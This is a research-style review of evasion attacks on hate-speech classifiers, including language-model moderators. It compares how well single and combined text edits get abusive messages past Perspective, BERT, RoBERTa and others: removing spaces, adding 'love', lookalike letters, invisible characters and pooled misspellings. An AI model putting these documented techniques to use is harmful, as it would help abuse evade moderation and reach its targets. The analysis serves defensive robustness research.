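Suppose misspelling gets 40 of 100 abusive messages past a classifier and splitting words gets 30 past, with 15 messages in both groups. An evader who always picked whichever edit worked on each message would get 40 + 30 − 15 = 55 messages through. Such an evader can never do worse than the best single edit, because they could use that edit every time. *S2O* (2026) states the same rule from the defender's side, where accuracy against a pool of attacks can't be higher than accuracy against the most damaging one.

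Stacking both edits in the same message is not guaranteed to get more messages past the classifier. If the evader misspells and splits the words in all 100 messages, 70 might get through because some needed both edits, or only 20 because one edit undid the effect of the other.

A pool can gain a lot when its edits fool the classifier on different texts. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, used four programs that replace words with similar ones to attack four transformers that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each program alone had a success rate between 61 and 85 percent. At least one of the four succeeded on 96 to 98 percent of the texts, which is 13 to 21 points above the best single program. The programs follow different rules about which replacements they may make, so one may succeed on a text where another fails.

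Real evaders don't always choose the best edit. They have to test each edit on each text, and programs that choose word by word take shortcuts. TextBugger, for example, could reach its limit on changes to the meaning after editing the first few words and fail on a text that a single kind of edit would have gotten past the classifier.

Some researchers define combined attacks to include single edits. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) let an attacker use each kind of edit up to a set number of times, or not at all. If the attacker may swap one pair of neighboring vowels and replace "nice" with a synonym, "This house is nice" has six versions, from the original to "This huose is pleasant". A perfect search through such a set can't do worse than a single edit, but the sets quickly become too large to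 search. A text of 300 characters has about 20 billion versions with up to four letters deleted and one replaced.

### Three baselines for success rates

Whether a combination of attacks compounds depends on the success rate expected of it. Pharmacologists also have to choose an expected effect when they test two drugs together, and *Analysis of drug combinations* (Foucquier and Guedj, 2015) compares the usual methods. The table applies three of them to two edits with attack success rates a and b.

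| Baseline | Formula | a = 40%, b = 30% | a = 80%, b = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single rate | The larger of a and b | 40% | 80% |
| Independence | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 58% | 94% |
| Sum | a + b | 70% | 150% |

The independence baseline assumes that knowing whether one edit works on a text doesn't help predict whether the other will. In the first example, one edit fails on 60 percent of texts and the other fails on 70 percent of those, so both fail on 42 percent of all texts.

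If the combination of those two edits succeeds 62 percent of the time, it compounds by the first two baselines but not by the sum. At 50 percent, it compounds only by the first. An evader deciding whether to add a second edit needs only the best single rate as a baseline, but a researcher who wants to know whether each edit makes the other more effective needs a stricter one.

Compounding can be hard to detect when each attack already succeeds often. If two attacks succeed 80 and 70 percent of the time, their combined success rate cannot exceed the sum, which is over 100 percent, and it can exceed the 94 percent expected under independence by at most 6 points. The word-based models from 2018 are an extreme case, since removing the spaces left their F1 at or near zero and a second edit could hardly lower it further.

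A similar limit may explain one result in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on ordinary tasks, not evasion. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, rewriting the questions in the style of second-language speakers lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 20.6 points, and severe typos lowered it by 19.1. Together they lowered it by 26.9 points, well below the sum of 39.7. The model started at 69.2 percent, so a drop as large as the sum would have left it at 29.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. On a conversation test, the combined drop exceeded the sum of the separate drops for two of the four models.

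Independence is often too generous a prediction. A text just above the threshold may get past with almost any edit, while one far above it may resist them all. *Drug Combinations* gives a version of the formula that allows for this, where a is the larger rate and r is the correlation between a text's susceptibility to each edit:

combined rate = a + b(1 − a)(1 − r)

For rates of 40 and 30 percent, this gives 58 percent when r is 0, 49 percent when r is 0.5 and 40 percent when r is 1. If their successes had been independent, the four programs that Raina and Gales pooled would have fooled the classifiers on more than 99 percent of texts, slightly above the actual share.

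Researchers who keep the result for each text can compare the stack with a perfect chooser on the same texts, without assuming anything about correlation. In the example of 100 messages, the chooser got 55 through. If the stack gets 62 through, at least seven of those messages needed both edits.

Even then, the reason may be the number of edits rather than the mixture. Foucquier and Guedj describe a drug that has a 25 percent effect at one dose and a 91 percent effect at twice the dose. Someone who treated the two doses as different drugs would conclude that they compound, since 91 percent is far above the 50 percent expected from adding their effects and the 44 percent expected if they acted independently. Similarly, two typos may fool a classifier more than twice as often as one. A fair test of whether typos and split words help each other would compare texts containing one of each with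 texts containing two typos and texts containing two split words.

### Edits that add up to a changed decision

Two edits can fool a classifier only as a pair even if neither makes the other stronger. In logistic regression, the weighted sum z is the log-odds that a message is hate speech. Suppose a message has log-odds of 2.0, each edit lowers them by 1.2, and the classifier flags any message above 0. Either edit alone leaves the log-odds at 0.8, so the classifier still flags the message, but both together lower them to -0.4, and it doesn't.

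| Message | Log-odds | Score | Threshold of 0.8 | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.0 | 0.88 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Either edit | 0.8 | 0.69 | Passes | Flagged |
| Both edits | −0.4 | 0.40 | Passes | Passes |

At a threshold of 0.5, the two edits succeed only when combined. If every message in a test set were like this one, each edit alone would have a success rate of zero and the pair would have a rate of 100 percent. That beats all three baselines, even though the effects of the edits only add up. At Coral's default threshold of 0.8, one edit is enough.

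Changes in score can be just as misleading, because they depend on where the message starts. In the table, one edit lowers the score by 0.19 and both together lower it by 0.48, more than twice as much. If the message had started at log-odds of 0.5, one edit would lower the score by 0.29 and both by 0.49, less than twice as much. This happens because the same change in log-odds moves the score most when the score is near 0.5. A researcher can avoid the problem by converting each score back to log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), and checking whether the changes from the separate edits add up to the change from both together.

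### Overlap and interference

The effects of edits that disable the same word don't add together. Suppose a word-based model gives "idiot" a weight of 3, gives every other word and the unknown token a weight of 0, and adds a constant of −1. "You are an idiot" then has log-odds of 2. Misspelling the insult lowers them to −1, and so does splitting it. Doing both also gives −1, so the second edit only makes the message harder to read. Misspelling a message before removing its spaces is also pointless against such a model, because the message becomes a single unknown token either way.

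The same two kinds of edit can add up if they affect different words. In "you are a stupid idiot", an evader could misspell "stupid" and split "idiot", which would remove the weight of each word. Zhang and colleagues don't let two edits change the same characters, but both edits can still fall within one word.

Removing spaces turns a message into an unknown token for a word-based model. That alone may not fool the model, so Gröndahl and colleagues also add "love" to push the decision toward harmless. Suppose a message starts with log-odds of 2 for hate speech. Removing the spaces reduces them to 0.5, and adding "love" lowers them by 1.5. Either edit alone leaves a score of 0.62, still above a threshold of 0.5, but both together give 0.27.

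That works only if "love" remains a separate word. If a program adds the word first and then removes every space, the model receives one unknown token, "youareanidiotlove", and the score returns to 0.62. *CARBEN* (2022) shows that the order of edits can also matter for images.

If an evader splits "idiot" into "id iot" and then removes all the spaces, the second edit undoes the first and leaves "youareanidiot". One edit can also expose another. Bast and colleagues call a complete lack of spaces trivial to detect, so a site could run a repair program on only the messages without spaces. If the program also corrects spelling, it may catch a typo that would have gone unnoticed in a normally spaced comment.

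### Two repairs in a row

Combined edits also make the defender's job harder. Suppose a site has to restore both the spaces and the spelling of a message before its classifier can recognize the insult. If each repair works 90 percent of the time, independently of the other, both work 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. With a third, equally reliable repair, all three work 73 percent of the time. If any failed repair lets the message through, the evader's success rate rises from 10 percent with one edit to 19 percent with two, which matches the independence baseline.

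The site does worse if one repair depends on the other. Suppose misspellings reduce the success rate of the spacing repair from 90 to 75 percent, and the spelling repair works 90 percent of the time once the spaces are right. Then the two repairs both succeed only 67.5 percent of the time.

Bast and colleagues measured this kind of dependence on Wikipedia sentences. They misspelled about a tenth of the words and removed all the spaces. Google's spell-checker corrected only 4.0 percent of the misspelled words, because a spell-checker has to find where a word begins and ends before it can correct it. After the researchers' own program had restored the spaces, the spell-checker corrected 81.2 percent, nearly as many as the 82.1 percent it corrected with perfect spacing.

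Misspellings also make it harder to restore spaces. Programs trained only on correct spelling tend to break up misspelled words, turning "unwnted" into "unw nted". One such program restored every space correctly in 80.2 percent of sentences, and training it on misspelled text raised that to 89.0 percent. Bast and colleagues found that correcting spelling and spacing at the same time would be impractical with their method, because it would have to keep track of too many possible readings.

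### Training one classifier against several attacks

A defender could instead train a single classifier to withstand every kind of edit. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this is sometimes impossible for image classifiers.

Their proof uses an artificial task with two classes, plus and minus. Each example has one strong feature that usually matches its class and many weak features that each lean slightly toward it. One attack makes a large change to a few features, enough to flip the strong one. Another makes a tiny change to every feature, enough to reverse the lean of all the weak ones. If the strong feature indicates plus and the weak ones indicate minus, the example could be a plus altered by the second attack or a minus altered by the first, and no classifier can tell which. A classifier's error rate, averaged over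 the two attacks, is therefore at least 50 percent, no better than guessing. For tiny changes combined with small rotations and shifts of an image, they proved a minimum error rate slightly below 50 percent.

Tramèr and Boneh also compared a pooled attack with a stacked one in which the two kinds of change share a budget, for example by using half the permitted noise and half the permitted rotation. Against a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of noise is never better than choosing the stronger one, because half as much noise has half the effect. If the two edits worth 1.2 each in the earlier example shared a budget this way, their combined effect would be 1.2 instead of 2.4. Mixing noise with rotation can beat the pooled attack even against a linear classifier. A rotation moves features around instead of adding to them, so its effect need not shrink in proportion to its size.

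They then tested models that they had trained against both kinds of change.

| Images | Changes | Accuracy against the pool | Accuracy against the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Tiny changes to all pixels, rotations and shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| Small photographs | Tiny changes to all pixels, rotations and shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Small photographs | Tiny changes to all pixels, large changes to a few | 61.1% | 58.0% |

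A classifier can therefore do well against an attacker who picks the single best change for each image, but much worse against one who mixes changes, even with no larger budget.

The difference between pools and stacks also applies to text, but the proofs don't carry over directly. Two letters can't be partly swapped, so text edits have no obvious shared budget. Tramèr and Boneh also caution that their artificial data are much simpler than real data. More importantly, their impossibility result depends on attacks that make the two classes indistinguishable. Readable edits don't do that, since people can still tell that "you are an idoit" is an insult. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that withstands all readable edits, though training one may be difficult.

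A classifier that relies on one word, such as "idiot", still resembles one that relies on the strong feature. It can ignore added harmless words, but a misspelling defeats it. A classifier that relies on many weak cues throughout a message can withstand one misspelling, but added words may outweigh the cues. Correcting the spelling first would ease this conflict in text.

Experiments on text suggest that training against several edits need not reduce accuracy much. Zhang and colleagues trained a character-based classifier of news stories against pairs of typo types. They counted a story as correctly classified only if the classifier got every permitted version right, and by that measure accuracy rose from about 60 percent to more than 86 percent. Accuracy on unedited stories stayed within a percentage point of its original 87.5 percent. But the typos could affect only the first 30 or 35 characters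 of each story. On film reviews, where a typo could fall anywhere, accuracy on unedited text fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that rank search results or rate chatbot answers. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. Training against several protected the models better than training against one, and also improved their performance on ordinary tasks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) took an image classifier that already resisted one kind of noise and trained it further against 21 attacks, one at a time. However, this extra training made the classifier slightly more vulnerable, on balance, across the whole set.

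## What experiments with combined attacks found

The best-known combined attack on hate speech classifiers removes every space from a message and adds the word "love", so "you are an idiot" becomes "youareanidiot love". Gröndahl and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and called it the most effective of their attacks. But removing the spaces alone defeated all five of their word-based models, and on the two character-based models a single edit worked better than the combination. Later experiments that tested edits separately and together mostly found that combinations did at most slightly better than the best single edit, and sometimes worse, though pooling two kinds of misspelling gave larger gains.

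### "Love" on the seven classifiers

The team added a harmless word because an evader can't be sure how a word-based model will treat a message without spaces. They added only one to keep the message readable, whereas their earlier attack had added 10 to 50. They chose "love" because it seemed unlikely to be common in hate speech.

The table gives F1 on the hate class. The last column is the lowest score that any of the six single edits produced.

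| Model | Unedited | Spaces removed | Spaces removed, "love" added | Best single edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Multilayer perceptron, characters | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| CNN+GRU, words (hate speech or anything else) | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, words (racist or sexist, or neither) | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, words (refugees and Muslims) | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
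| LSTM, words (racist or sexist, or neither) | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression, words | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The word-based models already scored at or near zero without "love", so adding it made almost no difference. It might matter against a model that associates unknown tokens with hate.

A character-based model has no unknown token for "love" to outweigh. The word adds only a few character sequences to a comment that averages 84 words, and it lowered the two scores by 0.02 and 0.01. Adding 10 to 50 non-hateful words, with the spaces left in place, lowered the scores much further. On these two models, the combined attack therefore fails even the easiest test of compounding, which is to beat the best single edit.

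The team expected a longer list of words to strengthen the combined attack, but they tested only "love". For a rough estimate of what a longer list might do, suppose the character-based logistic regression model started with precision and recall both at 0.75. Removing the spaces would then have made it miss about 38 percent of the comments it had caught, and adding 10 to 50 non-hateful words would have made it miss 49 percent. If the two edits succeeded independently, doing both would make it miss 68 percent and lower F1 to about 0.32. On the same assumptions, the attack with "love" made it miss about 41 percent.

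The paper labels its scores for the combined attack as macro F1, while Pajola reports the same scores after the attack as F1 on the hate class. Pajola's label must be right, because macro F1 would not have fallen to zero. The paper's starting scores for the CNN+GRU and LSTM networks also differ from Pajola's, which are the ones in the table above. For example, the paper gives 0.78 instead of 0.69 for the network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims. The difference may come from a second training run, but it doesn't affect the conclusion, since all four networks end at 0.00 or 0.01.

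### The same attack on Perspective

The combined attack did better on Perspective. After the attack, all nine sentences from the 2017 study scored between 0.15 and 0.37, below the team's target of 0.40. The paper compares these scores only with those of the 2017 edits, but Pajola also reports scores for typos, leetspeak, inserted spaces, removed spaces and added common words, each used alone.

The table shows how many of the nine sentences would pass at three thresholds. The second row gives the count for an evader who tries all five single edits on each sentence and keeps the one with the lowest score.

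| Edit | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces removed | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Best of five single edits for each sentence | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Spaces removed, "love" added | 9 | 9 | 9 |

At the two lower thresholds, the combined attack worked better than choosing the best single edit for each sentence. At 0.8, Coral's default threshold, removing the spaces was enough, and adding "love" made no further difference. The combined attack produced the lowest score for eight of the nine sentences. The exception was "It's stupid and wrong", which scored 0.35 with the combined attack and 0.29 with a typo.

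These scores fit the team's reason for pairing the edits. Without spaces, six of the sentences scored 0.51, so Perspective rated the unknown token as nearly neutral, and a slight reduction was enough to bring the score below 0.5. One sentence went from 0.95 to 0.51 when the team removed its spaces and to 0.37 when they also added "love". Removing the spaces caused most of the drop, lowering the log-odds by 2.90 compared with 0.57 for adding "love", but at a threshold of 0.5 the message passed only with both edits.

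Nine sentences with blunt insults are a small sample, however. The team also didn't test "love" by itself, so their results can't show whether the combination had a larger effect than its parts added together.

### Testing each edit separately

Without such tests, it's easy to credit the wrong edit. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), in a summary of earlier research, describes adding "love" as the most effective way to lower toxicity scores. Comparing results across studies can't replace these tests. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), a review, lists attacks that edit a text at several levels, such as characters and words, as a separate type. But the studies it covers used different classifiers and data, so a higher success rate for this type may be due to those differences rather than to combining edits.

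*On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* compares the effects of adding the word "love", removing spaces, and doing both on five classifiers, using a test set with 240 offensive tweets. Among them, NULI and vradivchev are based on BERT, MIDAS combines the votes of three older neural networks, and the lexicon flags any tweet that contains a word on its list. The table shows the percentage of offensive tweets that each classifier caught.

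| Classifier | Unedited | "Love" added | Spaces removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NULI | 61 | 61 | 67 | 61 |
| vradivchev | 69 | 55 | 61 | 55 |
| MIDAS | 66 | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 68 | 67 | 34 | 30 |
| Lexicon | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

Only Perspective did worse against the combination than against either edit alone. Of the tweets it had originally caught, it missed half when the spaces were removed, between 1 and 2 percent when "love" was added, and 56 percent when both edits were made. The attack therefore compounds by all three baselines, which are the 50 percent from removing the spaces alone, the 51 percent expected if the edits act independently, and the 51.5 percent from adding their separate effects. But the margin is small, since the combination got only about 10 more tweets through than removing the spaces alone and about 7 more than the sum of the separate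 effects.

The excess may mean only that the two effects add up in log-odds, since removing the spaces leaves many messages close to the classification threshold, where adding "love" can push them across.

Against both BERT-based classifiers, removing spaces and adding "love" worked exactly as well as adding "love" alone. According to the paper, these classifiers use word segmentation, which restores the missing spaces, so only the added word has an effect. Spaces are also restored in the text checked against the lexicon, and added words don't affect it.

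MIDAS detected none of the tweets after their spaces were removed, but it detected 2 percent when "love" was also added. A second edit can therefore make an attack slightly less effective by adding a word the classifier recognizes. With word segmentation added, MIDAS detected 33 percent of the tweets edited both ways.

In *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection*, Wunderlin (2022) repeated the attack in German with "Liebe" in place of "love". The test used 850 texts from each of three collections, and 213 of the 2,550 texts were hate speech. Wunderlin used Perspective's score for attacks on identity, which is closer to hate speech than its toxicity score, and counted a text as hateful if it scored above 0.65. Perspective had not yet moved its German service to the byte-level model. The table gives F1 on the hate class.

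| Collection | Hateful texts | Unedited | Spaces removed | Spaces removed, "Liebe" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter and Facebook posts | 41 | 0.216 | 0.114 | 0.028 |
| Tweets from 2021 | 133 | 0.465 | 0.267 | 0.156 |
| Newspaper comments | 39 | 0.312 | 0.109 | 0.164 |
| All | 213 | 0.344 | 0.165 | 0.128 |

Adding "Liebe" lowered the scores further on the social media posts but raised the score on the newspaper comments. That increase may be due to chance, because only 39 of the newspaper comments were hateful and catching two more of them would be enough to cause it.

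Leetspeak throughout the text lowered Perspective's F1 to zero on all three collections, and so did a space between every two letters, as in "i h a t e y o u". Both edits were stronger than the combination, so the combined attack doesn't beat the best-single-edit baseline in German. Adding "Liebe" did make space removal more effective overall.

Wunderlin also tested HateMonitors, a classifier that represents each text with BERT and another language model. It almost never assigned the "hate speech" label, so Wunderlin counted its "offensive" label as hateful too. Removing the spaces lowered its F1 from 0.249 to 0.017, and also adding "Liebe" lowered it to zero. As with the word-based models from 2018, the first edit caused almost all of the drop.

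### Disguising words that are already disguised

Kahu and Ahuja tested five single edits and two combinations on their collection of hateful tweets. Typos were the weakest of the single edits. The other four were:

- invisible characters inserted between the letters of the most toxic word
- letters in up to three toxic words replaced with lookalikes from other scripts, which they call leetspeak
- underscores in place of spaces, as in "you_are_an_idiot"
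- all spaces removed

The table gives percentages of all posts. The first column is the share that Perspective rated as toxic (above 0.66) before the edit but not after it. The second is the share that Perspective did not score, and the third is the sum of the two. HateSonar scored every post.

| Edit | Perspective: no longer toxic | Perspective: no score | Perspective: total | HateSonar: no longer flagged |
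|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 46.9 | 2.0 | 48.9 | 40.6 |
| Lookalike letters | 57.2 | 16.0 | 73.2 | 47.7 |
| Underscores | 78.5 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 67.2 |
| Spaces removed | 79.8 | 3.6 | 83.4 | 48.3 |
| Underscores and lookalike letters | 79.8 | 7.0 | 86.8 | 68.2 |
| Invisible characters and lookalike letters | 49.7 | 33.9 | 83.6 | 47.8 |

The paper's headline claim is that its best attack evades detection for 86.8 percent of hateful text. That figure includes the 7 percent of posts that Perspective wouldn't score, replying that it needed more training data for the language, apparently because the posts contained so many foreign characters. The attack succeeds on these posts only if the website publishes them unscored instead of holding them for a moderator.

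Kahu and Ahuja are right that combining underscores with lookalike letters worked better than either edit alone, but on Perspective the gain over underscores alone was small. With unscored posts excluded, the combination moved 79.8 percent of posts out of the toxic range, and underscores alone moved 78.5 percent. Removing the spaces, a single edit, moved as many posts as the combination and lowered the average toxicity score more, by 0.47 compared with 0.42.

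The success rates are probably higher among posts that Perspective first rated as toxic. At least 79.8 percent of the posts must have started in the toxic range, since that many left it. If the share was 85 percent, underscores succeeded on 92 percent of the toxic posts, lookalike letters on 67 percent and the combination on 94 percent. If the two attacks worked independently, the combination would be expected to succeed on 97.5 percent. Underscores alone were so effective that no combination could do much better in this test.

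The effect of combining edits is easier to see with HateSonar because single edits worked less often on it. Using lookalike letters as well as underscores raised the share of posts it no longer flagged from 67.2 to 68.2 percent. Using invisible characters as well as lookalike letters raised it from 47.7 to 47.8 percent. If HateSonar had flagged every post at first and the edits worked independently, the expected shares would be 83 percent for the first pair and 69 percent for the second.

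This is probably because both edits in each pair disable the same words. The invisible characters go into the most toxic word, which is also one of the words that get lookalike letters. Similarly, if a program splits text only at spaces, underscores turn the entire post into one unfamiliar token, whatever its letters.

How well invisible characters and lookalike letters work against Perspective depends on how one counts the posts without a score. The table gives success rates for each way of counting, again as percentages of the posts.

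| Posts without a score | Invisible characters | Lookalike letters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as blocked | 46.9 | 57.2 | 49.7 |
| Count as passed | 48.9 | 73.2 | 83.6 |
| Left out | 47.9 | 68.1 | 75.2 |

If unscored posts count as blocked, adding the second edit made the attack less effective, because it caused Perspective to reject a third of the posts as being in an unsupported language. If unscored posts count as passed or are left out, the combination worked better than either edit alone. Its success rate was still below the rate expected if the two edits worked independently, which is 86 percent with unscored posts counted as passed and 83 percent with them left out. Whether an evader gains or loses by adding the second edit therefore depends on how a site treats unscored posts.

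### Pooling invented and real misspellings

Le and colleagues found larger gains with a pooled attack. For each important word, it tries misspellings generated by TextBugger and misspellings that ANTHRO collected from real posts, then keeps the one that lowers the score most.

The team attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, first on their own and then with three repair programs that process the text before it reaches the classifier. The repair programs remove accents, replace lookalike characters with ordinary letters, and correct misspellings. The table compares the pool's attack success rate with that of the better single attack program, in percent.

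| Classifier and data | Better single program | Pool | Better single program, with repairs | Pool, with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, toxic comments | 76 | 82 | 73 | 85 |
| BERT, hate speech | 94 | 97 | 64 | 79 |
| BERT, cyberbullying | 78 | 88 | 70 | 84 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 84 | 91 | 80 | 88 |
| RoBERTa, hate speech | 93 | 97 | 91 | 93 |
| RoBERTa, cyberbullying | 78 | 89 | 82 | 91 |

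The pool beat the better single program in every case, which a word-by-word search doesn't guarantee. But its success rate was always lower than it would have been if the two programs' successes were independent. On BERT and toxic comments without repairs, for example, TextBugger succeeded on 76 percent of texts and ANTHRO on 72 percent. The pool would have succeeded on 93 percent under independence, but it succeeded on 82 percent. Both programs probably failed on many of the same texts.

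On BERT, the pool's advantage grew from 3–10 points to 12–15 points once the repair programs were in place. Spelling correction undoes many individual misspellings, so a second source of them becomes more useful. The attacker needs only one misspelling of an important word to get past the repair programs, and the two sets differ enough that one may contain such a misspelling when the other doesn't.

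Part of the increase arises because repairs left the pool more room to improve on TextBugger. Without repairs, TextBugger alone succeeded on 94 percent of the hate speech texts, so the pool could gain at most 6 points. It gained 3, or half. With repairs, it gained 15 of a possible 36 points, or 42 percent. On toxic comments, repairs raised the pool's share of the possible gain from 25 to 44 percent, but on cyberbullying the share hardly changed (45 to 47 percent). The larger gains help an evader whatever their cause, but only the results on toxic comments clearly suggest that repairs make the two sets of misspellings complement each other better.

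The advantage didn't grow overall on RoBERTa. The repair programs weakened TextBugger there, especially on hate speech, where its success rate fell from 87 to 57 percent. ANTHRO's rate fell only from 93 to 91 percent, so adding TextBugger to the pool helped little. The 2-point gain is within the variation between the team's repeated runs of 200 texts each.

The pool also had more misspellings to try for each word than either program alone, so some of its advantage may come from the longer search rather than the mixture of sources. One way to test this would be to give TextBugger as many candidates as the pool had. The success rates also don't show how many of the successful messages contained both kinds of misspelling. The pool could have succeeded by using TextBugger on some texts and ANTHRO on others, or by mixing them within a text.

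Le and colleagues also used the pool to attack Perspective, with comments from a sample of 200 toxic texts. They report that Perspective's precision fell to 0.12. Because all the texts were toxic, "precision" here probably means the share that Perspective still detected as toxic.

Pooling can matter most when a classifier is built to resist one kind of edit. The team trained a network that reads a code for how each word sounds instead of its spelling, so "stupid" and "stuupid" get the same code. ANTHRO, which chooses misspellings that sound like the original, fooled this network on only 14 percent of toxic comments and 15 percent of cyberbullying texts. The pool fooled it on 86 and 92 percent, because TextBugger's misspellings often change the sound. A BERT classifier trained on real misspellings from news comments resisted the pool better. The pool fooled it on 72 and 67 percent of the texts,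 compared with 41 and 35 percent for ANTHRO alone. The team gives no rates for TextBugger alone against these two classifiers, so TextBugger may account for nearly all of the pool's success.

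## Transformers and large language models as moderators

Most of the classifiers that researchers attacked in 2018 replaced an unfamiliar word with the unknown token. Transformers, including large language models, rarely do this, because they split words into pieces small enough to represent almost any string. They can also use the rest of a message to work out what a damaged word means. Both abilities help, but the misspellings that Le and colleagues collected from real posts still got most abusive texts past BERT and RoBERTa. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found similar weaknesses in much larger models.

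### What subword tokens do with an edit

A subword tokenizer is a program that splits text into pieces for the model. Before training, developers build its fixed vocabulary of common words, shorter fragments and single characters. One common method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighboring pieces that occur together most often. This joins frequent words into single pieces and leaves rare words split into several.

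Suppose a tokenizer's vocabulary contains every letter plus "you", "are", "area", "an", "id", "it" and "idiot". It splits each word from left to right, always taking the longest matching piece, as BERT's tokenizer does.

| Message | Tokens |
|---|---|
| you are an idiot | you, are, an, idiot |
| you are an idoit | you, are, an, id, o, it |
| you are an id iot | you, are, an, id, i, o, t |
| youareanidiot | you, area, n, idiot |

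The misspelling "idoit" is no longer an unknown word, but the model receives it as "id", "o" and "it", none of which is insulting on its own. To recognize the insult, the model must have learned that this sequence can stand for "idiot", or infer it from the preceding words "you are an".

In the message without spaces, the tokenizer takes "area" and never goes back to try "are", unlike the dictionary program that restores spaces. The word "idiot" stays whole only by chance. If the vocabulary also contained "ni", the tokenizer would take that next and leave "d", "i", "o" and "t". The same edit can therefore split a word for one model and leave it whole for another. Many tokenizers also use separate pieces for the beginning and the middle of a word, so "idiot" inside a longer string may not produce the token the model learned from ordinary sentences. Other tokenizers compare different ways of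 splitting the whole string and choose the most probable, which should recover run-together words more often.

### Reading through noise

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, measured how much text corruption language models can handle. They wanted to stop people from pasting exam questions into chatbots, so they inserted invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark. With one insertion after each character, "the" becomes six tokens, three of them noise. The table gives the percentage of grade-school math problems that four models solved. The first three write out their reasoning before they answer.

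| Model | Unedited | One insertion | Two insertions | Three insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The insertions break up words and add noise. To separate these effects, the team gave models clean problems split into single characters. Llama 3.1 70B still solved 88.3 percent, and Qwen3-32B fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 percent. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9 to 24.0 percent. Large models can therefore handle words spelled out letter by letter, and most of their loss in accuracy comes from the noise.

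The tokenizer can worsen the effect of noise. When the team inserted the letter "A" instead of an invisible character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2 percent of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two A's each time. The tokenizer had joined many of the single A's to neighboring letters, so the original letters became part of unrelated tokens. When the team forced it to keep every character separate, a single A no longer lowered accuracy more than two.

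Zhuo and colleagues propose that the models use implicit denoising, in which the network gives more weight to the real characters as it processes the text. Some of the model's attention heads, which control how much each token draws on the others, did concentrate on the real characters. The team presents this as a hypothesis because many other parts of the network also affect the result. They had first guessed that the models find the pattern of the noise and then copy out the real characters one by one. But the models rewrote the problems in whole words and did much worse on longer problems, although a copying rule would work at any length.

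Qwen3-30B also did better when it wrote out a clean version of the text, which a moderator that returns only a label cannot do. Without its reasoning mode, it was right in 50 percent of the responses that attempted a clean version and 33 percent of those that didn't. Telling it to remove the noise before answering raised its overall accuracy from 43.4 to 66.0 percent, and one worked example raised it to 78.8 percent.

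One test in the study resembles a stacked attack. The team put harmless background text before each problem and then inserted noise throughout.

| Text given to Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original problem | 94.1% |
| Longest background text added | 93.2% |
| One invisible character after each character | 43.4% |
| Both | 5.2% |

The background text alone lowered the score by 0.9 points and the noise alone by 50.7, but together they lowered it by 88.9, far more than the sum of their separate effects. However, the background text also contained noise, so the larger drop may be due to the amount of noise rather than the combination. The result also may not apply to moderation, because misreading one number is enough to get a math problem wrong, whereas a moderator can recognize an insult from its gist.

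### The 2018 edits on two German classifiers

Wunderlin's thesis, which repeated the "love" attack in German, also tested typos, leetspeak and two ways of inserting spaces. Neither Perspective's older German model nor HateMonitors was a transformer trained end to end to detect hate speech. HateMonitors splits rare words into subwords, runs the text through two language models, and classifies the resulting numbers with a set of decision trees. The table gives F1 on the hate class for all 2,550 texts, counting HateMonitors' "offensive" label as hate.

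| Edit | Perspective | HateMonitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.249 |
| Typos | 0.241 | 0.167 |
| Spaces inserted at random | 0.214 | 0.093 |
| Spaces removed | 0.165 | 0.017 |
| Spaces removed, "Liebe" added | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| Leetspeak | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A space between every two letters | 0.000 | 0.000 |

On the word-based models from 2018, typos did the least damage on average, followed by inserted spaces, leetspeak and space removal. The order is the same in German, except that leetspeak does more damage than space removal. The comparison leaves out long lists of harmless words, because Wunderlin didn't test them.

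Subwords seem to have helped HateMonitors with typos, as Wunderlin suspects, but less with spaces. Typos made it stop flagging 58 percent of the texts it had flagged, and random spaces made it stop flagging 87 percent. Typos also made it start flagging 22 percent of the texts it had not flagged, and random spaces 7 percent. Leetspeak may have done so much damage partly because HateMonitors replaces numbers with the word "number" before it splits the text. If it also replaces digits inside words, it garbles leetspeak spellings further.

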